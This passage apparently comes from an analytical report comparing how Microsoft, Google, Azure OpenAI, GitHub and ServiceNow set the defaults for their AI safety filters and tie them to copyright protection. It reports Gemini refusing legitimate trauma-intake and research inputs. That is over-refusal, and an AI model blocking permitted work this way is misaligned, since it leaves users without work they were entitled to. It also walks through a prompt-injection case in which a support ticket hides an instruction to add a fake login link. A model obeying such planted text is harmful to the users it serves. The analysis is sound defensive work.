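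Customers also have different needs, as Microsoft acknowledges, but in the same sentence it says that Standard and Strict help keep unwanted email out of mailboxes in most situations. That may be a claim only about catching bad mail, in which case both levels could still block too much good mail. Microsoft's other statements are harder to reconcile with the default. It says the presets balance keeping harmful content away from users against unnecessary disruption, so it has already taken false positives into account. Microsoft's *Set up steps for the Standard or Strict preset security policies* advises putting users on Strict if they need more aggressive detection and an administrator is available to review their blocked mail, and putting everyone else on Standard. The guide allows for custom policies in some cases, but it does not recommend the default for any group of users.

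Differing needs are therefore a good reason to let customers choose level 1, but a poor reason to start everyone there.

A better defence is that customers who never change the settings aren't typical. A small firm with no IT staff may have nobody checking the quarantine, so a wrongly blocked message could stay there until Microsoft deletes it. Level 3 might therefore be right for most customers but wrong for those who would keep it only because it was the default. But the same firm is probably less able to notice and recover from a successful phishing attack, and Standard at least notifies users about much of their quarantined mail. Outsiders can't judge which consideration is stronger unless Microsoft publishes error rates for each level, ideally by customer size.

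Level 1 could also be defended as a trial setting, but an administrator would have to come back and raise it after the customer has dealt with the first false positives, because Microsoft doesn't raise it automatically. More customers are probably in this position now, because Microsoft (2026) scheduled Defender to be added to more of its subscriptions between June and September. It told administrators that the basic protections would be on by default and that they should "consider" enabling Standard or Strict.

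## Google's Gemini API, where adjustable filters went from on to off

Microsoft left the default for its phishing filter below the levels it recommends. Google, by contrast, began switching off the Gemini API's adjustable filters by default in September 2024, one generation of models at a time, but barely changed the wording of its advice to developers.

The table shows what applied when a developer set nothing, according to archived copies of Google's guide and an announcement from September 2024.

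| Date | Default |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Block text with a medium or high probability of being unsafe ("Block some") |
| September 2024 | No adjustable filters on two new versions of Gemini 1.5 |
| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models, "Block some" for the rest |
| October 2026 | "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later |

### How the default changed

In July 2024, Google offered adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. By default, all four blocked prompts and responses with a medium or higher probability of being harmful.

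On September 24, 2024, Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced that Google would not apply the filters to these versions by default, so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them. The software developer Simon Willison called this "a welcome change" on his blog.

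Some applications probably got the new default without their developers doing anything. Developers can request a model by a general name, such as "gemini-1.5-flash", and Google decides which version answers. Google (2026) records in its changelog that it pointed this name to the new version on November 21, 2024. An application that used the name and set no thresholds would have lost its filters that day. Google was more careful in October 2026, when it began storing developers' requests by default on one of its paid services but applied the change only to new projects.

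The September 24 changelog entry lists the two new models and a new filter for election-related content, but leaves out that the other filters were now off by default.

By November 2025, the default depended on whether a model was stable. Newer stable models blocked nothing by default, while the rest, including previews, still blocked content with a medium or higher probability of harm. This made some sense, because a company knows less about how a preview model behaves. The default now depends on the model's generation, so the current rule applies to previews too. Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025 and the 2.0 models in June 2026, so "2.5 and later" now covers every general-purpose Gemini model still in service.

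### What developers can adjust and what stays on

The Gemini API now has five adjustable filters. Four cover the original categories, and the fifth targets jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures. The Gemini API guide no longer lists the election filter, but Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers who use Gemini through the app-building platform Firebase, still lists it for some models and regions.

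Other protections stay on regardless of the developer's settings. Besides child safety, Google lists protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons in the Firebase guide. It also blocks responses that could expose sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers.

With the adjustable filters off, Google therefore still runs some checks, but for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and the less extreme kinds of dangerous content, an application relies on the model's own training and whatever safeguards the developer adds.

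### Advice that moved with the default

Google gave developers almost the same advice in its guide in July 2024 and October 2026. It told them that the default settings work for most uses and that they should adjust them only if their application consistently requires it. In 2024, following that advice kept a filter that blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, but by October 2026 it left the adjustable filters off because the default had changed.

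The default and the recommendation in the Gemini API guide still match, but only because the recommendation weakened along with the default. Someone who compared them on a single day would not see that either had changed.

Google also changed its explanation. In 2024 it said it was removing the default filters to let developers decide for themselves. Now it says that the models are safe enough without the filters and that most developers should leave the settings alone. The 2024 explanation depended on developers making a choice, but if they respond to defaults as people do elsewhere, many would not have made one.

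Google's advice to its cloud customers is more cautious. Its guides for Google Cloud and Firebase warn that Gemini can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. They say customers can configure the filters to "further enhance safety", but don't recommend doing so. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, an overview for cloud customers, goes further. It advises customers who want to ensure "content and brand safety" to use content filters alongside their system instructions (standing instructions to the model).

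Most companies with a public chatbot would presumably want that. For them, Google recommends using the filters on Google Cloud, even though they are off by default. Google doesn't name a threshold, so even the loosest active filter would satisfy the recommendation.

Google has also changed the terms that developers accept. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), effective that December, developers were to lower their safety settings only if this was necessary and appropriate for their use. The 2025 version, effective that May, kept this sentence even though the newest models' adjustable filters were already off by default. Under the 2026 version, effective in March, developers are instead "responsible for determining" the necessary and appropriate settings.

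This wording fits the current default better. However, Google encourages most developers in its guide to leave the filters off, while its contract makes them responsible for that choice.

The contract also still allows Google to review applications with "less restrictive" safety settings. It is unclear which applications this now covers, since the default is "Off" and no setting is less restrictive than that. The Firebase guide reminds developers who choose "Block few", which blocks only high-probability content, to make sure they still comply with Google's usage policy, even though "Block few" is stricter than the default.

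One restriction in the terms does support a looser default. Developers may not use the API in services aimed at or likely to be used by people under 18, so Google doesn't need a default suited to a children's app.

### Guides that still gave the old default

Parts of Google's documentation were not updated for a long time. In May 2025, eight months after the announcement, Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, an earlier version of the Firebase guide, still said the default was to block content with a medium or high probability of harm. Google's Chinese Firebase site still said this in May 2026. The English guide from October 2026 gives no default.

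In November 2025, the Gemini API guide contradicted itself about the safety filters. In one paragraph, Google told developers that the filters by default blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Below the next table, it gave the default for newer stable models as "Block none". Google also wrote that developers couldn't turn the filters off in AI Studio, its web tool for trying out models, but listed "Off" among the AI Studio settings.

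The Google Cloud guide had the same kind of error in July 2026. Google gave "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models in the list of thresholds and in the instructions for the web console. But in the instructions for REST, a common way for programs to send requests over the web, it marked blocking content rated medium and above as the default. Those instructions aren't only for older models, because their sample command uses Gemini 2.5 Flash.

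A developer who thinks a filter is on when it is off will have trouble noticing the mistake, because the application seems to work normally until someone sees a harmful response. The opposite mistake is easier to notice because responses soon get blocked. A developer can avoid relying on the default by setting every threshold explicitly.

Even an explicit threshold doesn't guarantee constant strictness, because Google may change the classifier behind the filter when it releases a new model. On a Google forum, a developer using the name ChrisMICDUP described sending the same abusive message, which included a threat to kill, to the old and new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the old version, the filter rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it, but with the new version the ratings were low and negligible. A developer who kept the filter at "Block some" would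 have blocked the message before the upgrade but not after it.

That is a single report about a model Google has since retired. But Google confirms in its cloud guide that the filters have no version numbers of their own and may change with the model. Developers don't always choose when the model changes. In October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

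### What "Off" hides

Google still returns its ratings with "Block none", but not with "Off". A developer could therefore run an application on "Block none" for a week, count how many responses each threshold would have stopped, and read a sample of them to see how many were harmful.

This makes "Off" a poor starting point for deciding whether an application needs a filter. On Google Cloud, "Block none" isn't available to every customer, and the current Gemini API guide no longer lists it, though Google recommends it to Firebase developers who have their own moderation system. Cloud customers without access to "Block none" can still get ratings by choosing "Block few", but they then have to block some content to get them.

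If the November 2025 guide was right about the default, the later move from "Block none" to "Off" didn't let more content through, but it removed the ratings that developers could have used to check on the model. Alternatively, the default may already have been "Off", and Google only corrected its description.

Google doesn't charge for the filters, so cost doesn't explain why customers would leave them off. The filters could slow down responses, but Google doesn't give this as a reason for the default.

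### Does a safer model need a weaker filter?

Google's argument is reasonable in principle. If a model rarely produces anything harmful, a filter has little to catch but can still block harmless responses by mistake.

The invented figures from the earlier chatbot example can illustrate this if we apply them to responses instead of requests. With an older model that produces 1,000 harmful responses in a million, the middle threshold blocks about 12 harmless responses for each harmful one it stops. If a newer model produces only 100, the same filter blocks 80 of them along with 9,999 harmless responses, or about 125 harmless responses for each harmful one. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block should use the middle threshold with the old model, but would be better off with no filter than with that threshold on the new one.

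But the loose threshold would be better still. It catches half of the harmful responses and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. With the newer model, it stops 50 harmful responses and about 1,000 harmless ones, or 20 harmless for each harmful, well within the limit of 100. In this example, turning the filter off makes sense only if the model produces fewer than about 20 harmful responses in a million. A safer model can therefore justify a weaker filter but not necessarily "Off", and Google's explanation leaves out why it skipped "Block few".

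The example also assumes that the filter catches the same share of harmful responses from both models. That may be wrong, because the harmful responses that remain are the ones that training failed to prevent. If the filter tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the training did, it will catch a smaller share of these responses, which strengthens Google's case. If it tends to miss different kinds, it could be worth keeping even for a very safe model.

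The argument is weakest for the jailbreak filter, which is also off by default. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the model's training, so good training is a poor reason to leave the filter off. A popular public chatbot will attract people who try jailbreaks, even if most users of an internal company tool never do. A low average rate of harmful responses across all of Google's customers is weak evidence of a low rate for that chatbot.

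Relying on training also shifts control over strictness from developers to Google, because developers can adjust a filter but not the model's training. The technology news site Techzine reported on a developer named Darcy, whose apps help therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies process reports of traumatic events. According to Darcy, Gemini began refusing to process material about sexual violence despite his safety settings, and some users got stuck partway through intake interviews with clients. Turning filters off would not have helped him if the refusals came from the model itself.

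### How safe is Gemini without its filters?

Google trains its models to avoid the content that the filters look for. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that generation of models, lists hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit content among the things Google's policies are meant to prevent. The original four filters therefore partly duplicate the training, as Google's argument implies. Judging whether the training works well enough to replace them would require knowing how often the model still produces such content.

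Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. For text, the change was 0.10%, which suggests that the two models performed about equally on the test. This doesn't show how safe either model was, because both could have been very safe or both could have had the same problem.

Google has been clearer about the test conditions for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google ran all the safety tests without filters to measure the model's own behaviour, which is the right way to test a claim about inherent safety. It found major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category. But Gemma is a different family of models from Gemini, and a test without filters can't show how much a filter would add.

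An older independent test, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, graded systems on how they responded to users with malicious or vulnerable intent. Gemini 1.5 Pro received a "Good", meaning it gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as a reference system. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model, received a better grade, "Very Good", as did two Claude models from Anthropic. MLCommons tested Gemini through the API with an optional setting, so the grade doesn't measure the model apart from its safeguards. Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

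There is better evidence that Google's safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) tested Gemini on ordinary images and had to change the default settings. The text filters were adjustable, but the image filters were locked without a higher-tier account, and 2% of the tasks went unanswered as a result.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gemini, which the researchers used to rate TikTok content. Its safety system refused about 1.1% of the inputs. Refusals were most common for nudity, at about 4.8%, so the audit undercounted some of the material it was looking for. Even under worst-case assumptions, though, the refusals changed the main figures by no more than 3 percentage points. The safety system may have been right about what the content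 showed, but the researchers still needed ratings for it.

These two studies support giving developers control over the filters, and they make a looser default easier to defend. They don't show how much harmful content the filters would have stopped in an ordinary chatbot, and the refusals in the TikTok audit could have come from protections that developers can't turn off.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a current Gemini model with its filters on and off. A test would send the model the same prompts with the filters off and at each of the three active thresholds, then count the harmful responses that got through and the harmless ones that were blocked. It would need to report ordinary prompts and jailbreak attempts separately, since a filter could be nearly useless for ordinary prompts but valuable against jailbreaks. Without such a test, Google's claim that its models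 are safe enough without the filters is plausible but unproven.

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation in which outside organisations, including MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, are to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on questions that Google can't see in advance. If they ran the tests with the filters both off and on, they could measure how much protection a developer gives up by keeping the default.

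## Azure OpenAI, where copyright protection required filters once off by default

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI. Unlike Google with the Gemini API, it keeps the four main harm filters on by default, at the medium threshold. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. The filters check both users' prompts and the model's answers.

Azure OpenAI's default is stronger than most, because a customer who changes no settings still gets filters that block some content. In Microsoft's examples, the default blocks a message telling someone to kill themselves, which counts as medium severity, but allows "I hate you! You are so stupid", which counts as low. Microsoft trained and tested the filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

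Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that the default medium threshold can sometimes block legitimate inputs and suggested creating a custom filter.

Microsoft may have loosened the default for image models. The October 2024 version of its *Default content safety policies* lists the low-severity threshold mentioned earlier, but the June 2026 version lists medium severity.

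For the four harm categories, then, there is no clear gap. The gap was in the filters that Microsoft required for copyright protection.

### What Microsoft promised, and on what conditions

A company that uses AI to write text could face a copyright claim if the model reproduces a newspaper article or a song. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against such claims and pay any judgments against them. When Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, it made coverage conditional on "required guardrails and mitigations".

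Microsoft's July 2026 terms set five conditions for copyright protection. The customer must not have disabled or interfered with the product's filters, must not use the output in a way that it knows or should know is likely to infringe someone's rights, and must have sufficient rights to the material it puts in. The claim can't be about trademarks. If the product has adjustable safety systems, the customer must also have implemented everything on a separate list.

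That list, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, varies with the application's purpose. Since December 1, 2023, a customer offering open text generation, such as a writing assistant, has had to run two additional filters in blocking mode. One detects known text, including lyrics, articles and recipes. The other detects jailbreaks, presumably because users might use them to extract text the model would otherwise withhold.

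For applications that generate code, customers must also set the jailbreak filter to block, but they can run the filter for public code in log-only mode if they comply with the licences it cites. Microsoft requires no additional filters for other uses, so a company that only used a model to sort support tickets would probably not have needed any.

Microsoft controls the safety systems in its ready-made Copilot assistants, and it says customers who follow the terms "automatically get" copyright protection. Azure OpenAI customers have more control over the filters but must also prove that they configured them correctly.

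### When the filters became the default

Microsoft introduced the filters for jailbreaks, known text and public code as a public preview on November 15, 2023 (Zarfati, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*), only 16 days before the requirement took effect. Microsoft's changelog, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, described all three as optional and off by default. A customer who wanted copyright protection for a writing assistant therefore had to turn on two of them.

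According to the changelog, the default changed in July 2024 for new text deployments, which are customers' own configured instances of a model. By default, they now blocked jailbreaks and known text, and flagged but did not block code that matched public code. Existing deployments kept their old settings, as existing email customers did when Microsoft changed the default for its attachment filter.

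The filters were therefore off by default for new customers for at least seven months after Microsoft began requiring them, and they could stay off much longer for customers with older deployments. Microsoft has since retired many of the models from that period, but it can automatically upgrade a deployment to a newer model, and its announcement doesn't cover what happens to the filter settings when it does.

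In November 2024, the introduction to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* still described the filters as off by default, while a table further down listed them as on. By February 2025, Microsoft had corrected the introduction in *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. The changelog is the best evidence for when the default changed because it announces the change, and the October 2024 list of default policies is consistent with it.

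The November table probably contained a different mistake. It listed the filter for prompt injection hidden in documents as on, but the July announcement doesn't mention that filter, and the February guide lists it as off.

The default is less clear for chat models that also accept images. In both October 2024 and June 2026, Microsoft's lists of defaults included the known-text filter for text models but not for these. The February 2025 guide says the filter is on by default and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of model. Customers who use a model that accepts images for writing and want copyright protection should check the setting.

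There was a reasonable case for leaving the filters off at first. They were new, and some customers had no use for them. A company licensed to reproduce song lyrics, for example, wouldn't want a filter that blocks them. But preview status alone can't explain the default, because the filters had been on by default for about two months before they became generally available. MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates* reports that Microsoft declared the jailbreak and known-text filters generally available around the launch of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came to Azure in September 2024.

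Microsoft could also have set the default according to each customer's intended use. It notes that customers may have stated their use cases on an access form, so it may already have known which of them were building writing tools.

### A customer who kept the defaults and was sued

Suppose a small publisher launched a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI in February 2024 and left the filters at their default settings. In March the assistant reproduced most of a newspaper article, the newspaper sued, and the publisher asked Microsoft to defend it.

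The publisher must show that it met every condition. It never disabled a filter, and we can assume that it acted in good faith and had the rights to its own material. But it would have difficulty showing that it had all the required mitigations in place.

| Requirement for a writing assistant | Default in early 2024 | Default for new text deployments since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known-text filter in blocking mode | Off | On |
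| Jailbreak filter in blocking mode | Off | On |
| System instruction to avoid copyright infringement | Customer must add it | Customer must add it |
| Test report on reproduction of other people's content | Customer must produce it | Customer must produce it |

The publisher needed to turn on the two filters and also add a system instruction telling the model to prevent copyright infringement. The instruction is easy to add because Microsoft provides sample wording.

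The test report took more work. The publisher had to test its assistant for output that reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant and continuing problem, and keep a report to give Microsoft if there was a claim. If it never ran the tests, it could not meet this requirement after the newspaper sued.

If the assistant had reproduced the article in September 2024 instead, the outcome would probably have been the same, because the July change didn't affect existing deployments. If the publisher had created a new deployment in August, both filters would have been on, but the publisher would still have lacked the instruction and the report. Even now, a customer who relies entirely on the defaults doesn't qualify for the copyright protection. The licensing adviser SAMexpert likewise writes in its August *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that the requirements apply even to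 customers who leave the default settings unchanged.

The publisher could still win the lawsuit, and Microsoft could choose to help, but the commitment would not oblige Microsoft to pay for the defence. The publisher might even have to defend Microsoft, because customers' licensing agreements can require them to defend the company against intellectual property claims. Under the July 2026 terms, the commitment lifts that obligation only for customers who meet the conditions.

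A customer can also lose protection by using Azure's asynchronous filter, which makes an application faster by showing users text before the filter has finished checking it. Since May 21, 2024, the commitment has excluded any text that this filter later flags as known material. The customer keeps protection for flagged code if it complies with the cited licence.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for matching code

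GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, comes with a similar condition. Users can allow or block suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub's guide for individual subscribers, if they choose "Block", Copilot compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code on GitHub, and hides matches and near matches.

Microsoft's documents have differed on what customers must do to qualify for copyright protection. Under the list of mitigations, they can either choose "Block" or comply with the licences that Copilot cites. Under the July 2024 terms, *GitHub Offerings*, only "Block" counts. A training page, *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, also mentions only blocking. A company that allowed matches and followed every licence would therefore have qualified under the list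 but not under the other two documents.

Allowing matches also means more work for developers. GitHub says Copilot shows them the matching code, the file it appears in and any licence it detects. Someone still has to read the licence and do what it requires, such as crediting the original author.

It's unclear whether the filter was, or is, off by default. GitHub's May 2026 guide explains both options without giving a default. Microsoft's training page tells administrators how to select "Block" and save the change, and GitHub tells customers they are protected if they "have enabled" the filter. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least some customers start with the filter off. In September 2026, GitHub described general policies that determine whether features start on or off when an enterprise hasn't configured them, but it's unclear whether these policies apply to this filter.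 A gap between the default setting and the one required for copyright protection is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

Developers often can't choose the setting themselves, because those who get Copilot through an employer on GitHub's enterprise service inherit the employer's setting. According to GitHub, if a developer belongs to several organisations with different settings, the most restrictive one applies. One organisation's stricter setting can therefore determine what a developer sees while working for another.

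According to a post on Microsoft's blog, even with the "Block" setting, the filter doesn't currently apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own. A company could therefore have the required setting and still receive code that the filter never checked. The company would still meet the condition as literally worded, because the condition concerns the setting.

### What is still off by default

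Two protections against prompt injection on Azure OpenAI remained off by default in June 2026. One filters for injections hidden in documents, and Microsoft leaves it out of its list of defaults.

The other is Spotlighting, a preview feature that marks documents as less trustworthy than instructions from the user or developer. It does this by converting the documents to base-64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If an email contains a hidden command to forward confidential files, the encoding is meant to make the model less likely to follow it.

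Microsoft doesn't charge for Spotlighting but lists several drawbacks. Encoded documents use more tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for, and large documents may exceed the model's input limit. Base-64 encoding makes text about a third longer and can increase the number of tokens by even more. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answers, which could confuse users. Spotlighting works through only one of Azure's developer interfaces.

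These are good reasons not to turn Spotlighting on for everyone. A chatbot that never reads outside documents would gain nothing from it. But Microsoft recommends it for applications that need additional protection, especially if they handle uploaded files or external web content. The default is therefore weaker than the recommendation for an assistant that summarises incoming email.

The copyright commitment doesn't require either protection, so customers who leave them off don't lose their legal cover.

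### A price that customers may not notice

Microsoft gives customers a financial reason to use the filters by making them a condition of legal protection, which advice alone would not do. Suppose a company thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of facing a copyright claim that would cost $2 million. The protection is then worth about $2,000 a year on average. The company should meet the conditions if the extra work and the wrongly blocked answers cost less than that, even if it sees no other benefit in the filters.

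The requirements are also much more precise than Microsoft's advice to start with a restrictive filter and relax it later. They specify which filters are required and whether each one has to block. One likely reason is that Microsoft would have to pay for copyright claims.

The risk of losing copyright protection can influence only customers who know about it. British workers who opt out of a workplace pension lose their employer's contribution straight away, whereas an Azure customer with the wrong filter setting may notice nothing until someone sues. Microsoft warned in its 2024 guide that the copyright commitment required some of the optional filters in certain scenarios, but customers had to consult a separate list to find out which ones.

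Someone fixing a different problem can also accidentally lose the copyright protection. On Microsoft's forum, Din (2026) advised a customer with too many false positives to disable the jailbreak filter. Microsoft's guide to these filters suggests switching from blocking to log-only mode in that situation, and its sample code does this for the jailbreak filter. The guide doesn't mention copyright. A developer who followed either suggestion for a writing assistant would no longer meet the requirements for protection. A company can reduce this risk by setting a minimum filter policy for all its teams.

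Customers also have to keep checking the list, because Microsoft can change it without changing the main contract. Microsoft generally gives them six months to adopt new requirements for existing products, but requirements for new products and features can apply from launch. The contract can also change without much notice. SAMexpert reports that in its June update, Microsoft removed a clause confirming that the commitment covered Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, and didn't mention this in its summary of changes. Customers kept their protection because the separate list still included the product.

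The financial incentive is also limited to copyright. The list doesn't require a particular threshold for hate speech or self-harm, and the law, rather than this commitment, determines who is liable for those harms. A customer could set all four harm filters to block only high-severity content and still have every filter on the list. It's unclear whether Microsoft would treat that as interfering with the filters, which its general terms prohibit, or as ordinary use of a setting every customer can change.

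## ServiceNow, which builds on other companies' models and sets its own filter defaults

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run IT support, human resources and customer service. Its AI features, called Now Assist, can summarise a support ticket, draft a reply or answer an employee's question. They run on ServiceNow's own models or on models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When ServiceNow builds on Microsoft's cloud and sells the result, it is both an integrator and a vendor.

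ServiceNow's filter, Now Assist Guardian, looks for offensive content, prompt injection and sensitive topics such as pay. ServiceNow has since renamed Now Assist "ServiceNow Otto" and the filter "AI Guardian".

### One support ticket, from employee to model and back

Suppose an IT support worker asks Now Assist to summarise a ticket. Whoever filed the ticket has hidden an instruction in it, telling the model to put a link to a fake login page in the summary.

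ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) describes what happens next. Now Assist removes personal information before the request reaches the model, and a classifier checks both the request and the model's answer. If the classifier misses the hidden instruction, the worker sees the summary, which may include the fake link. If the classifier detects the instruction, the result depends on the customer's settings. In log-only mode, Guardian records the attempt and the worker still sees the summary. In blocking mode, the worker gets an error message instead.

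Several parties have a say in that result.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which model answers | ServiceNow, unless the customer picks another |
| Which company's classifier checks the text | ServiceNow, unless the customer picks another |
| How the classifier scores the text | The company that built the classifier |
| How severe a problem must be before Guardian acts | ServiceNow, unless the customer changes the level |
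| Whether Guardian logs or blocks | ServiceNow, unless the customer changes the action |
| Whether to continue after a sensitive-topic warning | The employee |

The sensitive-topic filter in the last row is unusual because end users can overrule it. It works only in ServiceNow's chatbot for human resources and customer service. When the filter is triggered, the chatbot offers to connect the employee with a person or open an HR case. If the filter is wrong, the employee can answer with one click that the topic isn't sensitive and carry on.

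Employees learn much less when Guardian blocks something as offensive or as prompt injection. Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee who answered common questions about Guardian on the company's community site, writes that when a ticket summary is blocked, the message is "There was an error summarizing your incident." Most people would take that for a technical fault and may never report a false positive, so an administrator would have to find it in the logs.

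### Whose classifier checks the text

Customers can choose between ServiceNow's own classifier and ones from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, at no extra cost. In *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, another ServiceNow employee, MdKamranA, writes that the default classifier depends on where the model runs. Microsoft's classifier checks models on Azure, Amazon's checks models on Amazon's cloud, and ServiceNow's classifier checks all other models, including Google's.

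Under this rule, a customer who picks a model for the quality of its summaries also picks a safety classifier, perhaps without realising it. ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Australia* (2026), which cover four successive platform releases, warn that the Zurich release may route some customers to outside models they haven't opted into. If the classifier depends on the model, those customers' classifier would change too.

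Other ServiceNow documents don't fit MdKamranA's rule. In *Configuring Now Assist Guardian*, a post on the same community site, Sharon Barnes describes ServiceNow's own classifier as the default without mentioning where the model is hosted. ServiceNow's *Setup a Guardrail Service Provider* (2026) says only one provider can be active at a time, but under the rule a customer who uses models on both Azure and Amazon would need two. ServiceNow may have changed how this works between versions. Customers can avoid the uncertainty by choosing a provider themselves.

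The choice matters because the same level may not be equally strict with every provider. Guardian's levels resemble Azure's, with "Low" flagging even slight hints of a problem and "High" flagging only the clearest cases. Bedrock's levels are reversed, so ServiceNow has to translate between the scales, and it doesn't appear to have published how. A customer who stays on "Medium" but changes provider could get more or less blocking than before.

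Even ServiceNow's own classifier uses other companies' models. The *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* lists two: VirtueGuard-Text-Lite, from Virtue AI, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that ServiceNow gets through Microsoft Azure. MdKamranA explains that the first model scans everything and the second reviews only what the first has flagged. The second can therefore remove false positives but cannot catch harmful text that the first missed.

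ServiceNow tunes the first model's thresholds to catch as much as possible while keeping false positives very low, according to MdKamranA, who doesn't say how low. Snyder tells customers they can find false positive rates in Guardian's model cards, but the card for these two models has none. Customers who want to know how often Guardian would wrongly block their employees have to measure it themselves.

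Some customers already have a filter in their own Azure, Amazon or Google account, with their own thresholds and lists of banned words. They can connect that account to Guardian, which then applies the same configuration inside ServiceNow. According to ServiceNow's *Configuring a Guardrail Service Provider* (2026), they can also connect a filter they built themselves. The threshold may then be set by a cloud team that never opens ServiceNow. If that team loosened the configuration for another project, the filter on the HR assistant could become looser too.

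### From off to logging, and possibly to blocking

ServiceNow has strengthened Guardian's defaults since 2025, but its documents disagree about how far.

| Filter | Default in 2025 | Default after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | Off until an administrator activates it | Log only, for supported skills |
| Prompt injection | Log only | Log only or block, depending on the document |

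In 2025, administrators had to activate the filter for offensive content separately for each area, such as IT support or human resources. ServiceNow's *Activate offensiveness protection for generative AI* (2026) still gives instructions for doing this. Since the Zurich Patch 10 and Australia Patch 3 updates, according to the combined release notes, Guardian has logged offensive content by default in the skills that support the filter. "Skill" is ServiceNow's term for a single AI function, such as summarising a ticket.

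ServiceNow had started turning on AI skills earlier, in Zurich Patch 4. For existing customers, it turned on skills they had never configured but left off any they had deliberately turned off. As a result, some customers who hadn't made a choice could get new AI skills while the filter for offensive content was still off. Snyder describes Guardian as an additional layer on top of the models' training, so these customers still had some protection.

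The default for prompt injection is harder to establish because ServiceNow's documentation differs between versions. According to the July 2025 version of *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), Guardian logs these attacks, and blocking them is optional. In the March 2026 version of *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026), the default is to block and log attacks of medium severity or higher.

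Several other documents contradict this. ServiceNow's overview of Guardian, also dated March, gives logging as the default. So do the combined release notes from June, even though they cover the update that turned Guardian on by default. The March guide itself includes a screenshot with logging selected. However, a summary at the top of ServiceNow's *Now Assist release notes* for Zurich says that Guardian blocks by default.

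ServiceNow's German site has a copy of the March guide with the same date but different text, which says Guardian only logs attacks by default. The English version is probably newer, because it also explains how to configure individual skills, a feature that ServiceNow's release notes list under Australia Patch 3. That is a reason to believe the English version, but the release notes for that patch mention only logging. Customers can check their own systems, because ServiceNow's log table gives each filter's status as "Monitor", "Block" or "Off".

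This determines whether the support worker with the doctored ticket sees the fake link. An administrator who has read only the March guide may believe that Guardian is blocking such attacks when it is just recording them.

According to the March guide, however, prompt injection detection is not on by default for what ServiceNow calls Platform skills or for custom skills, which customers build themselves. Snyder wrote that Guardian didn't work with custom skills as of late 2025, but administrators can now turn it on for them manually.

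Logging would have been a reasonable default for custom skills, because ServiceNow hasn't tested them and the people who build them may not know much about prompt injection. There is still a case for leaving them out, since ServiceNow can't predict what text they will handle and a filter could interrupt a process that works.

ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* (2026), a guide to setting up AI agents, lists turning on Guardian for them as a separate step. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that security researchers had found risky default settings for Now Assist's agents. ServiceNow said the settings were intended, but updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

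### Why the filters were not on

Snyder says ServiceNow left the filters off by default because it wants customers to have a choice, because filters can block harmless content by mistake, and because customers should test them with a small group first.

As with Microsoft's phishing filter, the first is a reason to make the filters adjustable, but not a reason to start everyone on a weak setting. The other two are good reasons not to block from the first day, especially since ServiceNow hasn't published error rates.

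None of the three explains why the filter for offensive content wasn't at least logging. A false positive in log-only mode interrupts nobody, and a customer would need the logs for a test. Snyder recommends monitoring as a way to look for problems without affecting users. Price wasn't an obstacle, because Guardian is part of the Now Assist licence and customers don't pay for a response that it blocks. ServiceNow later made logging the default, which its own reasons had supported.

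Speed could be another reason not to block. Barnes warns that blocking can slow the model's answers, whereas Snyder tells customers not to expect a noticeable delay. Both could be right, because the classifier and the model run at the same time, but in blocking mode the answer presumably has to wait if the classifier finishes last.

### What gets a customer from logging to blocking

ServiceNow presents logging as a first stage. Since at least July 2025, it has advised customers in *Now Assist Guardian* (2025) to review the logs "for a period of time" before they turn on blocking. It doesn't say how long that period should be or what result should lead them to block.

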